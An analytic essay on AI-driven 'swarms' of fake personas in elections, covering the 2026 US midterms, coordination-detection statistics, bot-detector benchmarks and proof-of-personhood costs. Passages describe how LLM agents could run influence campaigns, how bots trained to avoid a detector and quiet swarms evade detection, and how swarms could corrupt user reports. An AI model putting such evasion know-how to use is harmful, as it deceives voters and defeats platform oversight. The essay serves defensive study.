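| Someone will use one in the 2028 campaign | Server records, AI company logs or leaked instructions show that agents chose the tactics | Investigators have good access to platforms' and AI companies' data and find no such records |
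| It will change the result | Researchers estimate that it moved more votes than the winner's margin in the deciding states | Their estimate is well below that margin |

Whether someone has used a swarm will also depend on the definition. A dozen agents can count as a swarm under the definition in the October 2026 paper on Africa, whereas the Guardian wrote of deployment at scale. A dozen personas in one Ohio Facebook group would meet the paper's definition, but they would not amount to large-scale disruption of a presidential election.

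An official accusation would not prove that an election had been manipulated. In a televised address in July 2026, President Donald Trump alleged that China had tried to influence the 2020 election. James Lindsay points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* that Trump offered no evidence that anyone had disrupted an election.

The claim about the result is the hardest to test, because nobody can rerun an election without the swarm. Researchers might approximate that test if a platform happened to remove a swarm from some areas weeks before others, by comparing how the two groups of areas voted. Otherwise they would have to match people's feeds with their survey answers, as Eady and colleagues did for 2016, and that method is too imprecise to show whether a swarm changed the result of a very close race.

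### What happened in the 2026 midterms

Russia, China and Iran all tried to influence the midterms of 3 November 2026, people familiar with US intelligence told Bloomberg for Drozdiak's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (2026). They described Russia as the most aggressive. Russian operators tried to discredit members of Congress who had supported Ukraine, Chinese operators focused on races that mattered to US policy on China, and Iranian operators attacked confidence in the electoral system. There was no evidence of foreign attempts to interfere with voting equipment or vote counts.

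Officials and researchers also feared that these governments would use AI models to plan large propaganda campaigns against the midterms. Less than three weeks before the vote, it was not clear that any of them was doing so.

One well-documented Russian effort relied on a single video. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a clip that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US intelligence centre that tracked foreign influence, describes the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The video was probably AI-generated, and more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account. The analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had made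 a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024.

By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from this without planning it, because the chatbots had no authoritative rebuttal to find yet. It is hard to say how many voters they misled. Only 8% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election (Bode and Groome, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, 2026). But people also see AI summaries when running ordinary searches, and about two in five respondents to a survey by a foundation of political consultants had received election details that way (Xinhua, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*, 2026).

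One account reached hundreds of thousands of people in a day, though many of them may have lived outside Texas. None of this required a swarm of personas that had spent months earning their neighbours' trust.

Platforms did find large networks of accounts. X suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iran, China and Russia, Sunil (2026) reports in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*. In August it had announced the discovery of a Chinese bot farm with 200,000 accounts. Only 200 of them were posting against AI data centres, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. In June, OpenAI had banned a cluster of ChatGPT users, probably Chinese, for writing comments that blamed data centres for families' electricity bills. A network of 200,000 accounts is larger than the swarms in the *Science* article, but a single simple script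 could run it.

American campaigns made the most visible use of AI. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million. Xinhua, China's state news agency, compares this with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Much of this material carried no notice that AI had made it, so it could mislead people. But a campaign chooses, approves and pays for each advertisement, which leaves few decisions to an AI agent.

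There were also signs of AI-assisted interference in other countries' politics. The Russian campaign in Latin America, which relied on unwitting local employees, mainly attacked Ukraine's reputation. But Antoniuk reports that some of its work seemed designed to influence domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

Kunst's forecast for the midterms has held up so far. This only slightly supports his forecast about 2028, because someone who thought swarms would never matter would also have predicted a quiet year.

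A swarm was also more likely to go unnoticed in 2026 than two years earlier, because the United States had fewer people looking for foreign influence operations. The Trump administration had dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and Brandt's old centre, saying they restricted free speech. "As the capabilities have ramped up, we have ramped down," Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told Drozdiak. Cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies had weakened too, according to DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026).

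### Reasons to expect slow adoption

Inga Trauthig, a propaganda researcher who had doubts about the warning, told the Guardian why swarms might take longer to arrive. She said politicians dislike giving up control of their message, propagandists still use older tools, and offline material still matters more. She also pointed out that AI microtargeting, which uses AI to fit messages to small groups or individuals, had fallen short of predictions in 2024.

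The events of 2026 best support her point about older tools. Shortly before the midterms, researchers who track such operations told NPR that Kremlin-backed groups were reviving tactics from earlier elections, as Bond reports in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). Those tactics can work quite well. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University measured the reach of 11 false stories that Storm-1516 had spread about Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and they describe the method in Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026). The group would invent a luxury purchase, publish the story online and have influencers pass it on to people inclined to believe it, who then repeated it themselves.

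Many of the stories contained a word that nobody had previously used about Zelenskyy, such as "Cartier" in the claim that his wife had spent a million dollars on the brand's jewellery. The researchers measured what share of X posts naming Zelenskyy also contained the new word before and after each story appeared. In the week after a story's release, posts with the word made up an average of 8% of all posts about him.

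A count like this presumably includes people who mocked or corrected the story, and it doesn't measure belief. Linvill thinks a story often doesn't have to be believed to have an effect. A politician who sees everyone discussing Zelenskyy's spending may assume that voters care about it. The *Science* paper predicts much the same effect from a swarm, and Storm-1516 achieved it with a handful of influencers. An operator who can use influencers has little reason to build thousands of personas unless platforms start removing the influencers or a swarm becomes much cheaper.

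Trauthig's point about control looks weaker. Bayar warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (2026), published two days after the midterms, that the growing number of campaign chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. Some politicians are evidently willing to take that risk. They might still refuse to let agents choose tactics in secret, since a candidate would have to answer for a swarm that started abusing voters. A foreign intelligence service could deny involvement, but it would still have reason to want control because its officers have to tell their superiors what they are doing and why.

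Offline material matters more in some countries than in others. Radio was the most widely used source of news across 38 African countries in 2024–2025, according to survey results that Schroeder and colleagues cite in their paper on Africa. This limits how many voters a swarm could reach directly. But they warn that journalists, election monitors and policymakers may treat social media as a measure of public opinion. A swarm could then mislead these groups even if most voters never saw its posts.

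Microtargeting's disappointing record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about AI and elections. It also fits the persuasion experiments, in which personalising messages added little. However, one slow election cycle is a poor guide to the next. Spending on AI-generated advertisements grew more than 2,700-fold from 2024 to 2026, if the figures are roughly comparable.

### Would cheaper agents bring swarms sooner?

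Agents also became more capable after Trauthig spoke. By October, Schafer was worried about how easily a hostile government could have AI agents run a whole campaign, from reconnaissance to making and distributing fake content. He did not point to a campaign that had worked this way, but in the hacking operation that Anthropic exposed, agents had already done most of the tactical work. Influence may be harder to automate than hacking, because an agent gets a signal when it breaks into a computer but not when it changes someone's mind.

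Marcus and colleagues' claim that it "costs pennies to coordinate a fake mob" is plausible for generating the text, but it may overstate how far the cost of coordination has fallen. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the use of small, cheap models in coordinated real-world campaigns "remains untested".

The price of text might not decide the timing. Suppose, for example, that a campaign with human staff costs $100,000: $40,000 for writers, $20,000 for managers, and $40,000 for accounts, equipment and promotion.

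| Who does the work | Writers | Managers | Accounts, equipment and promotion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $40,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| AI writes, people manage | About $0 | $20,000 | $40,000 | About $60,000 |
| Agents write and manage | About $0 | About $0 | $40,000 | About $40,000 |

Once AI writing is almost free, cheaper models save very little. The next big saving comes when agents can replace the managers, so progress in autonomy probably matters more for 2028 than cheaper models do. Even then, the campaign still has to pay the costs in the third column.

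Saving $60,000 would also matter little to a government that already employs hundreds of people for this work, and it may prefer staff it can supervise. A small company or local political group, however, might not be able to run a covert campaign without agents. The first real swarm could therefore appear in a town referendum or state primary, where few investigators would be watching, rather than in a presidential election.

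Kunst's forecast that swarms will be used in 2028 looks reasonable if it includes operations in which people still supply some of the judgement and local knowledge. Nothing that happened in 2026 supports the stronger claim that a swarm will change the election result.

Some evidence could arrive well before the vote on 7 November 2028. If swarms depend on personas that have spent months in a community, their operators will need those accounts running by early 2028 at the latest. Platforms and AI companies could start looking for them in 2027. An operator who only wanted to flood the last week of the campaign could wait until October, but would give up the slow infiltration that is supposed to make a swarm more dangerous than a botnet.

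## Can a swarm be detected?

Investigators who start looking for swarms in 2027 will need to distinguish personas run by one operator from real people who happen to agree. As a first defence, Schroeder and colleagues want software that continuously monitors live traffic for statistically unlikely coordination. It would look for hidden clusters of accounts that act together and for accounts whose versions of a story gradually converge.

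Detection software would check how accounts behave rather than whether their posts are true, because a swarm deceives people by using fake accounts, and every post could be accurate. But detecting coordination doesn't establish whether it is dishonest.

### How the method works

The *Science* article bases this proposal on a method from Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. Filippo Menczer worked on both papers. The method assumes that real users act fairly independently, so a surprising lack of independence is suspicious. It has four steps:

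1. Record what accounts do. Investigators guess how a campaign might behave and collect the relevant traces, such as links, images, hashtags, account names or posting times.
2. Connect each account to its traces. Popular items can count for less, since it means little that two accounts mention the same celebrity.
3. Measure how similar each pair of accounts is, and keep only the least likely links. In three of their five case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5% or 1%.
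4. Find clusters of accounts that are still connected. A person should then inspect them.

In tweets about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, the method picked out 315 of 2,945 accounts because they kept posting the same images. They formed three clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them.

A simplified example shows why the last two steps matter. Suppose each account re-shares 10 of 1,000 posts, chosen at random. The chance that two accounts have exactly five posts in common is:

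*P* = C(10, 5) × C(990, 5) / C(1,000, 10) ≈ 0.0000000075

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The top line counts the ways the second account could pick five of the first account's ten posts and five of the other 990. The bottom line counts all the ways it could pick ten of the 1,000 posts.

A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so even at a chance of 7.5 in a billion, roughly 3,750 pairs would match this closely by luck. A single match therefore doesn't prove collusion. Investigators could require more overlap, since only about 16 pairs would share exactly six posts by luck and probably none would share seven. They could also look for groups, since the expected number of trios in which every pair shares exactly five posts is only about 0.06. Even a small cluster would therefore be hard to explain as luck.

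Real people don't choose posts at random, though. If everyone picked ten from the same 50 popular posts, about 1.6% of pairs of people, or 8 billion pairs, would have exactly five posts in common. Those pairs would form enormous clusters without anyone coordinating.

### What counts as chance?

Pacheco and colleagues left for later work the calculation of how much similarity would arise by chance. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, did this for 26 known influence operations. They looked at how close in time two accounts acted on the same post, link or hashtag, and compared this with four models of how independent accounts might behave. One model allowed for each account's daily routine, and another for the rush of attention that a viral post gets.

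Each pair of accounts receives a score:

*Y* = −ln(*p*) − 1

Here *p* is the probability that independent accounts would act at least as closely together. The score averages 0 for independent pairs and is higher for coordinated ones. Whether investigators can detect a group depends on its average score (μ), its size (*k*) and the total number of accounts (*n*). The practical tests work when μ is above the smaller of these two values:

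√*n* / (*k* − 1)  and  √(2*n*(*n* − 1)) / (*k*(*k* − 1))

For 1,000 swarm accounts among a million, the threshold is about 1. For 100 swarm accounts it is about 10, so a small swarm has to coordinate much more obviously before anyone can find it. For the swarm of 1,000, no test is reliable below about 0.12, however much computing power it uses.

A swarm is easier to detect if it makes up a large share of a community. If all 40,000 people in the town had accounts, the threshold for the firm's 401 personas would be only about 0.36. If the platform examined the town separately, the personas would therefore be easiest to detect in the kind of place where they could most easily fake a majority.

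Combining several kinds of evidence also helps. In theory, if a group coordinates equally strongly in four independent ways, the threshold halves. In the real operations the gain was smaller, because a typical pair of accounts overlapped in only one or two of the seven kinds of action Iannucci and colleagues measured.

Their results depended heavily on what they treated as chance. Under the most permissive model, 84% of the networks they studied had a signal strong enough for the practical tests, compared with 36% under the model that allowed for viral posts. Their best method still recovered the known operations better than 20 earlier methods, although the two evaluations were not identical.

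The software also found an unusually dense cluster in almost every network, even when the cluster was not the influence operation. When the researchers pooled all seven kinds of action, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the cluster belonged to the operation, depending on which model of chance they used. A diagram of connected accounts is therefore weak evidence by itself. Iannucci and colleagues cite a case in which earlier studies suggested that different governments' operations were working together, but the statistical evidence disappeared once researchers added ordinary accounts for comparison.

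The simplest models of chance, which ignored daily routines and viral posts, identified the known operations best. Iannucci and colleagues think the test data may explain this, since platforms may have caught only the operations that hid badly. If so, a detector's success on past operations will overstate how well it would detect a careful swarm.

### When most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag real people if swarm accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 1,000 of them in a swarm, and a detector catches 95% of the swarm but wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 real users. It will flag 950 swarm accounts and 9,990 real people, so only about 9% of its flags will be correct.

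| Share of real users wrongly flagged | Swarm accounts flagged | Real users flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |

A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each account flagged in the first row would need 46 weeks of 40 hours to check them all, and the election might be over by then.

A platform can reduce false alarms by requiring several signs of coordination before it flags an account. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for signs of shared control among 27,270 AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. It found at least one sign, such as duplicate posts or numbered versions of the same name, in 3,734 agents, but three or more in only 20. A stricter rule leaves fewer accounts to check, but it may miss most of the accounts that share an operator.

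### Detectors tested on AI-driven accounts

A detector with a high accuracy score can still raise too many false alarms. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that classifies accounts one at a time, using their profiles, their patterns of posting and replying, and two tools that estimate whether AI wrote the text. It correctly classified 98.5% of the test accounts in one dataset, which came from the fox8 botnet and included equal numbers of bots and human users. In a second dataset, which contained 1,906 bots from a simulation and 1,000 genuine users, it correctly classified 97.5% of the test accounts.

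TRACE-Bot's published scores on the fox8 test imply that it missed 3 of 228 bots and wrongly flagged 4 of 228 people. At those rates, on a platform with 1,000 bots among a million accounts, about 95% of the accounts it flagged would belong to real people.

Each test also used bots from the same source as the bots TRACE-Bot had trained on. With only profile information, TRACE-Bot did just as well on fox8 and better on the simulated bots, where it reached 99% accuracy. It may have mostly learned how these two sets of bots filled in their profiles. Another operator's personas could look quite different, and Wang and colleagues tested only English-language Twitter data. Of 13 rival detectors and variants, ten scored below 70% on the simulated bots, including two that had scored above 96% on fox8.

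*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on bots that were not in their training data. The data came from a five-day experiment on a private social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread a message while avoiding a detector, though the paper does not describe them as LLM-driven. Detectors trained on older collections of Twitter bots were right only 39% to 56% of the time, and one of them labelled every account a bot.

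The detectors improved after the researchers retrained them on accounts from the experiment. The most accurate combination also used reports from the human participants. It was right about 80% of the time, and 87% of the accounts it flagged were bots, but it missed about a third of the bots. The scores seem to come from a test group that was about half bots, so the share of correct flags would be lower on a platform where bots are rare. Retraining the detectors for a new campaign also requires examples from it, which a platform may not have until the campaign has been running for a while.

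People weren't a reliable backup on their own. They never reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 of the bots. They also didn't get better at spotting bots over the five days, but nobody told them which of their reports were right.

Unlike these two tests, *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) looked for a coordinated group of LLM-written accounts. It used over a million messages posted between March and August 2025 in 195 public channels on the messaging app Telegram. Many of the messages were about the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran. The researchers added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram. An LLM wrote both the fake channels' ordinary posts and the posts that pushed a fictional story. Because the researchers knew which channels were fake, they could measure what each detector missed.

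Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting worked well only against campaigns with that feature. A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better, ranking campaign channels above almost all the real ones whenever the campaign pushed its story often, even if half the channels wrote in English and half in Russian. But when campaigns pushed a vaguer story less often, at most one of the ten most suspicious channels was fake.

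WIRED's description of AI-driven disinformation as "virtually impossible to detect" is too strong for loud campaigns, though it may be closer to the truth for quiet ones. The simulated campaigners in Orlando and colleagues' hashtag experiment would probably count as loud, because their posts were very alike. A swarm that stays quiet to avoid detection also loses some influence, because readers who rarely see its message are less likely to think that everyone agrees with it.

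### The arms race

Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to respond to better detectors by training swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real movements. Defenders would then have to update their detectors, and the cycle would repeat. In *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that this contest favours the attacker. An attacker can change its material cheaply, while a platform has to pay for verification and loses users' trust when it wrongly accuses them.

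*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) goes further and argues that manipulation by coordinated agents is "fundamentally difficult to detect", partly because agents resemble real people and can adapt to context. But the TeleTwin results suggest that the difficulty depends on how a campaign behaves. Platforms also have some advantages over attackers. They can see private information about accounts that outside researchers cannot, and an operator may not know which sign gave a persona away. The public audits that the *Science* paper calls for could help operators work this out if they revealed too much about how a detector works.

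### Real movements look coordinated too

The largest cluster Pacheco and colleagues found on one day before the 2018 US midterms contained 404 Twitter accounts. The accounts posted through an app called "Backfire Trump", which sent messages to the president about deaths from gun violence and called for stricter gun laws. The method correctly detected that the accounts were coordinated, but it could not distinguish fake personas from people who let an app post for a cause they support, which is more like signing a petition. Pacheco and colleagues warn that genuine users may coordinate for good reasons, as social movements do when they agree on a hashtag.

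Real users can also act together without planning to. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Iran and Israel, the Telegram channels in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's data published about ten times as many messages about the conflict as on a typical day that summer. A detector that reacted to sudden bursts would have flagged this activity when people most needed to discuss the news.

A detector that judges behaviour instead of truth can still flag some political groups more often than others. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their meaning-based detector to catch 80% of the channels in one of the quiet campaigns, it also flagged 16.6% of the real channels. It flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 16% of the pro-Russian ones, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones, and none of the Israeli ones. Some groups were small, so these rates are rough. In another test during the war, a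 detector that compared wording flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones.

These errors probably occur because innocent channels repeat the same news agencies or official sources, which makes them resemble a campaign. But a platform that removed flagged channels automatically would silence some political communities much more than others, and those communities would have good reason to call the system biased. Platforms should instead use a statistical alarm to choose which accounts to investigate, and base removals on evidence that someone else controls the accounts. They should also check error rates separately for different communities and languages.

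### Practising on simulated swarms

Defenders rarely have a real swarm to learn from, so Schroeder and colleagues want to test detectors on simulated ones. The *Science* paper says simulation "may be the only reliable window" into how swarms behave. Researchers would build an artificial social network that copies a platform's connections, posting rhythms and recommendation system, and then release a swarm into it. They would know which accounts belonged to the swarm, so they could see what a detector missed. They could then adjust it and repeat the test with different tactics. A system such as IO Factory could supply the campaigns.

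Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulation of Telegram in which an LLM played 100 real channels. The detector that had found every loud campaign in the real data did only slightly better than chance in the simulation. One model ran all the simulated channels, and they reacted to the same news, so their posts were very similar. The detector scored the typical ordinary channel as about 40 times more coordinated than its real counterpart, which made the fake ones harder to pick out.

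A platform that tuned its detector on this simulation might raise the alarm threshold to avoid flagging all the ordinary channels, and then miss real campaigns. The detector might also mistake a normal reaction to a crisis for an attack, because the simulated channels reacted much less sharply than real ones. On the first day of the war, the real channels' output about the conflict rose more than tenfold compared with the week before, while the simulated channels' output only doubled.

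Researchers can avoid part of this problem by adding simulated swarms to copies of real data, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did in their first set of tests. But the people in old data can't respond to the personas, so this method doesn't show what happens as a campaign spreads. In the full simulation, some ordinary channels repeated the campaign's story in their own words, and the detector flagged several of them as part of the campaign. A detector might also flag real people whom a swarm had persuaded.

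### AI shields

Schroeder and colleagues also propose optional "AI shields" for users. A shield would label posts that seemed likely to come from a swarm, briefly explain what was known about their origin, and let the user hide them or move them down the feed. A mistaken label would do less harm than a wrongful ban, since the post would stay online and each user could decide whether to trust the label.

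The label would have to show how uncertain the detector was. With the detector in the first row of the table, the label "probably a swarm" would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. An accurate label would give the account a 9% chance of belonging to a swarm, which many readers would either ignore or treat as an accusation. In the water referendum, a label like that on a real opponent's posts might make her neighbours stop listening to her.

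"How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy" suggests calculating the scores on each user's device to protect privacy. However, a phone has only the posts in its owner's feed, while coordination shows up across many accounts, so a shield would probably need information from the platform's detector or from other users.

The authors want users' anonymous, combined feedback to serve as a public early-warning system. They acknowledge that a swarm could corrupt it by approving its own posts and falsely reporting its opponents. Personas capable of swaying an online discussion about the water sale can also skew the count of reports.

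A platform could give more weight to reports from people whose earlier reports were accurate. When La Gatta and colleagues did this, the share of flagged accounts that were bots rose from 57.5% to 67.2%. But they could calculate each person's accuracy because they knew which accounts were bots. A platform would have to investigate a sample of reports itself, and a swarm's operator might try to build up a good record for its fake reporters before using them. The participants in the experiment were also trying to find bots, so it doesn't show how well the weighting would work against a swarm that filed false reports.

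## Can fake people be made too expensive to run?

A swarm can skew likes, comments and user reports because platforms count accounts, and extra accounts are cheap. An operator has a reason to add another persona as long as its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Many of the proposals by Schroeder and colleagues in the *Science* article therefore aim to raise the cost, by strengthening provenance (the evidence of who or what is behind an account), or to reduce the benefit, by making fake engagement less valuable.

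The hard part is charging the operator without charging everyone else. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* explains that, ideally, a person would get one verified identity for free and be unable to buy a second at any price. Real systems will fall short of that, so the essay proposes judging them by how much an attacker must pay for each extra identity.

### What a fake account costs now

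Most platforms check a new user's phone number by texting a code to it. Companies with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes in bulk and sell them to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Yara Kyrychenko and Sander van der Linden co-wrote both that paper and the swarm article.

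In the year to July 2025, the average verification code cost $0.08 for Facebook, $0.10 for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Prices differed even more between countries, averaging $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. Cheap codes can also fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90% with another, mostly because platforms recognise and block many virtual phone numbers.

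An operator can also buy ready-made accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a report from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, found average prices of 0.8 euro cents for an Instagram account, 1.3 for X and 8.6 for Facebook. At that price, 10,000 Instagram accounts would cost €80. Accounts that sell for less than a phone verification code are probably of poor quality, so a persona meant to pass as a neighbour might need a better account.

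The same researchers bought fake likes, comments and followers, and identified about 30,000 accounts that delivered them. Five weeks later, the seven platforms had removed an average of 50% of these accounts, up from 13% in the 2024 test. X had removed 82% and TikTok 4%. If X removed 82% of a swarm every five weeks, an operator keeping 10,000 accounts running for a year would need about 82,000 replacements, which would cost only $8,200 in phone codes. The greater loss would be each persona's followers and months of conversation. Careful personas would probably last longer than accounts that sell likes.

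Elections seem to increase demand for verification codes. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a code rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. Users of these apps can see which country a phone number comes from, so an operator needs local numbers. The Cambridge researchers found no such rise on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily post about another. This limits what one government can do. The UK passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, but an operator can still use a foreign number to run a persona in a British Facebook group.

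### How proof of personhood works

A phone number is a poor test of whether someone is a separate person, because one person can hold many. Proof of personhood would replace it with a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human, without saying which one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a system that works in five steps:

1. A person gives an issuer evidence that they are real and have not enrolled before. The evidence might be a passport, a tax number or an eye scan, but it has to depend at some point on something that happened offline.
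2. The issuer puts a credential on the person's phone and keeps as little information about them as possible.
3. When the person joins a website, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that proves the credential is valid without revealing it.
4. The site checks that nobody has already used the same credential there, and opens an account.
5. The credential expires after a while, or the person has to repeat a check, so that a thief or buyer can't use it forever.

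The fourth step may sound impossible if the site never sees the credential. In one common design, the phone solves this by calculating a tag:

*t* = H(*s*, *d*)

Here *s* is a secret number on the phone, *d* is the name of the site, and H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. A person always has the same tag on a given site, so the site can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. Another site has a different *d*, so the person's tag there is different, and the two sites can't tell from their tags that they share a user.

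This is the kind of "verified-yet-anonymous" posting that the *Science* paper calls for. In the water referendum, a resident could criticise the sale under a false name, and her neighbours would know she was one real person. Two employees of the firm could open two verified accounts, but not 401.

Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no single government or company can decide who counts as a person online. But with several issuers, people can collect more than one credential. If a site accepted three issuers and allowed three accounts per credential, each person could have nine accounts. An operator would then need 1,112 people, rather than 10,000, for 10,000 personas.

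Some of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded a company that issues such credentials. An employee of that company also contributed to the paper's ideas. The paper says it does not endorse any particular system.

### The price of 10,000 personas

Requiring a credential can stop an operator from inventing people, but the operator could still rent credentials from real people. Nobody has established what a rented credential would cost, so the last row of the table uses an invented price of $5 a month. The $1 monthly fee is also only an example, because the *Science* paper proposes "symbolic" subscription fees without naming an amount.

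| What the operator pays for | Each persona, for a year | 10,000 personas | Cost to an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone code for X | $0.10 | $1,000 | None |
| A phone code for WhatsApp | $1.02 | $10,200 | None |
| A phone code at the average Japanese price | $4.93 | $49,300 | None |
| A phone code for X and a fee of $1 a month | $12.10 | $121,000 | $12 |
| A rented credential at $5 a month | $60 | $600,000 | The time it takes to enrol |

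These sums leave out replacements, failed codes and the AI itself. A small fee would multiply the operator's costs by 121, which might stop a spammer who earns a few cents from each account, but a government could easily afford it. By the prosecutors' figures for 2016, a year of fees would have been less than 1% of the annual budget of the Internet Research Agency's wider project. Adler and colleagues note that fees are also hardest on people with low incomes. If paying accounts got more prominence, a fee could even help a rich operator drown out poor residents.

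Marcus and colleagues write that requiring proof of personhood for "high-reach interactions" would make it "financially ruinous" to run 10,000 accounts in secret. A cost of $600,000 a year may be ruinous for a small company, but not for a government. If the rules let each person open nine accounts, and each person still charged only $5 a month in total, the cost would fall to about $67,000, less than the cost with the fee. A rule that covered only posts with a large audience would also miss comments in small local groups, where much of the imagined personas' activity takes place.

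Keeping the scheme secret might be a bigger obstacle for the operator than paying rent for credentials. If the town council issued them, the water firm would have to recruit 401 residents. Even if each resident had only a 1% chance of telling someone about the offer, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would tell is 98%. A national or global credential would give much less protection because it doesn't show where its holder lives. The firm could rent from strangers abroad who had never heard of the referendum.

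### Who has a credential?

The largest system is World ID, from Altman's company Tools for Humanity. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to check that they have not enrolled before. In April 2026, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported the company's figure of 17.9 million World ID sign-ups, with roughly 1.1 million of its users in North America. In July, Eightco (2026), an investor in the project, said that more than 18 million people had passed the Orb check and 39 million had joined the wider network. Eighteen million is about 0.2% of the world's population. At the North American rate, roughly 100 people in a town of 40,000 would have a World ID.

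Most of the new uses are outside politics. Tinder lets US users show that a real person is behind a profile. In October 2026, World ID became available to Zoom's business customers, as Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call*. The software compares the Orb's photograph with a new selfie and the video feed, then puts a "Human" badge on the person's picture. One check lasts 24 hours by default, though employers can extend that to 30 days.

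Reddit's lighter approach, announced in March 2026, requires checks only for accounts that seem automated. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. The first checks use Face ID or passkeys, login keys that a person unlocks on a device. These make automation harder, but one employee could unlock the keys for many accounts. Reddit is also considering World ID and government ID services. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, wants outside companies to do the checking without learning people's Reddit usernames or giving Reddit their identities, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*.

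An optional credential is much less useful when few people have it. If only three of the 1,000 residents who discuss the water sale online have one, the firm's 401 personas make up 29% of the 1,398 unverified accounts, almost the same as their share of all accounts. If 900 residents have one, 80% of the unverified accounts are fake, and readers have a good reason to distrust them. But the remaining 20% are 100 real people, whom their neighbours would now probably ignore.

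### Exclusion, privacy and rented identities

Those 100 people would often be people already at a disadvantage. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Schroeder and colleagues accept this objection and call proof of personhood "no panacea". A site could reduce the harm by letting unverified people post and using credentials only to decide how much a like or vote counts. Some citizens would still have less influence than others.

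Eye scans avoid the need for documents but create a privacy problem. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning in May 2024, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". A year later, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the data it had collected there. The court found that the project had induced people to consent by offering them its cryptocurrency, and the Philippine privacy regulator reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. A credential needs millions of users to be of much use, but paying people to enrol can invalidate their consent. World now keeps a signed copy of the Orb's image on the user's own phone, which reduces the risk of a central leak.

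Rules that require real names would be simpler, but they could expose dissidents and whistleblowers. Anonymous credentials are much safer, though a government that issues them could deny them to its opponents. Dissidents who don't trust the mathematics that keeps the credentials anonymous may also stay silent, even if nobody could trace them.

The strongest evidence about rented identities comes from Idena, a small online network that paid its members in cryptocurrency and required them to prove regularly that they were unique humans. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how "puppeteers" soon began to control groups of real people, at best paying them to keep passing the test. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts and about 48% of the rewards, according to the same researchers' *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024).

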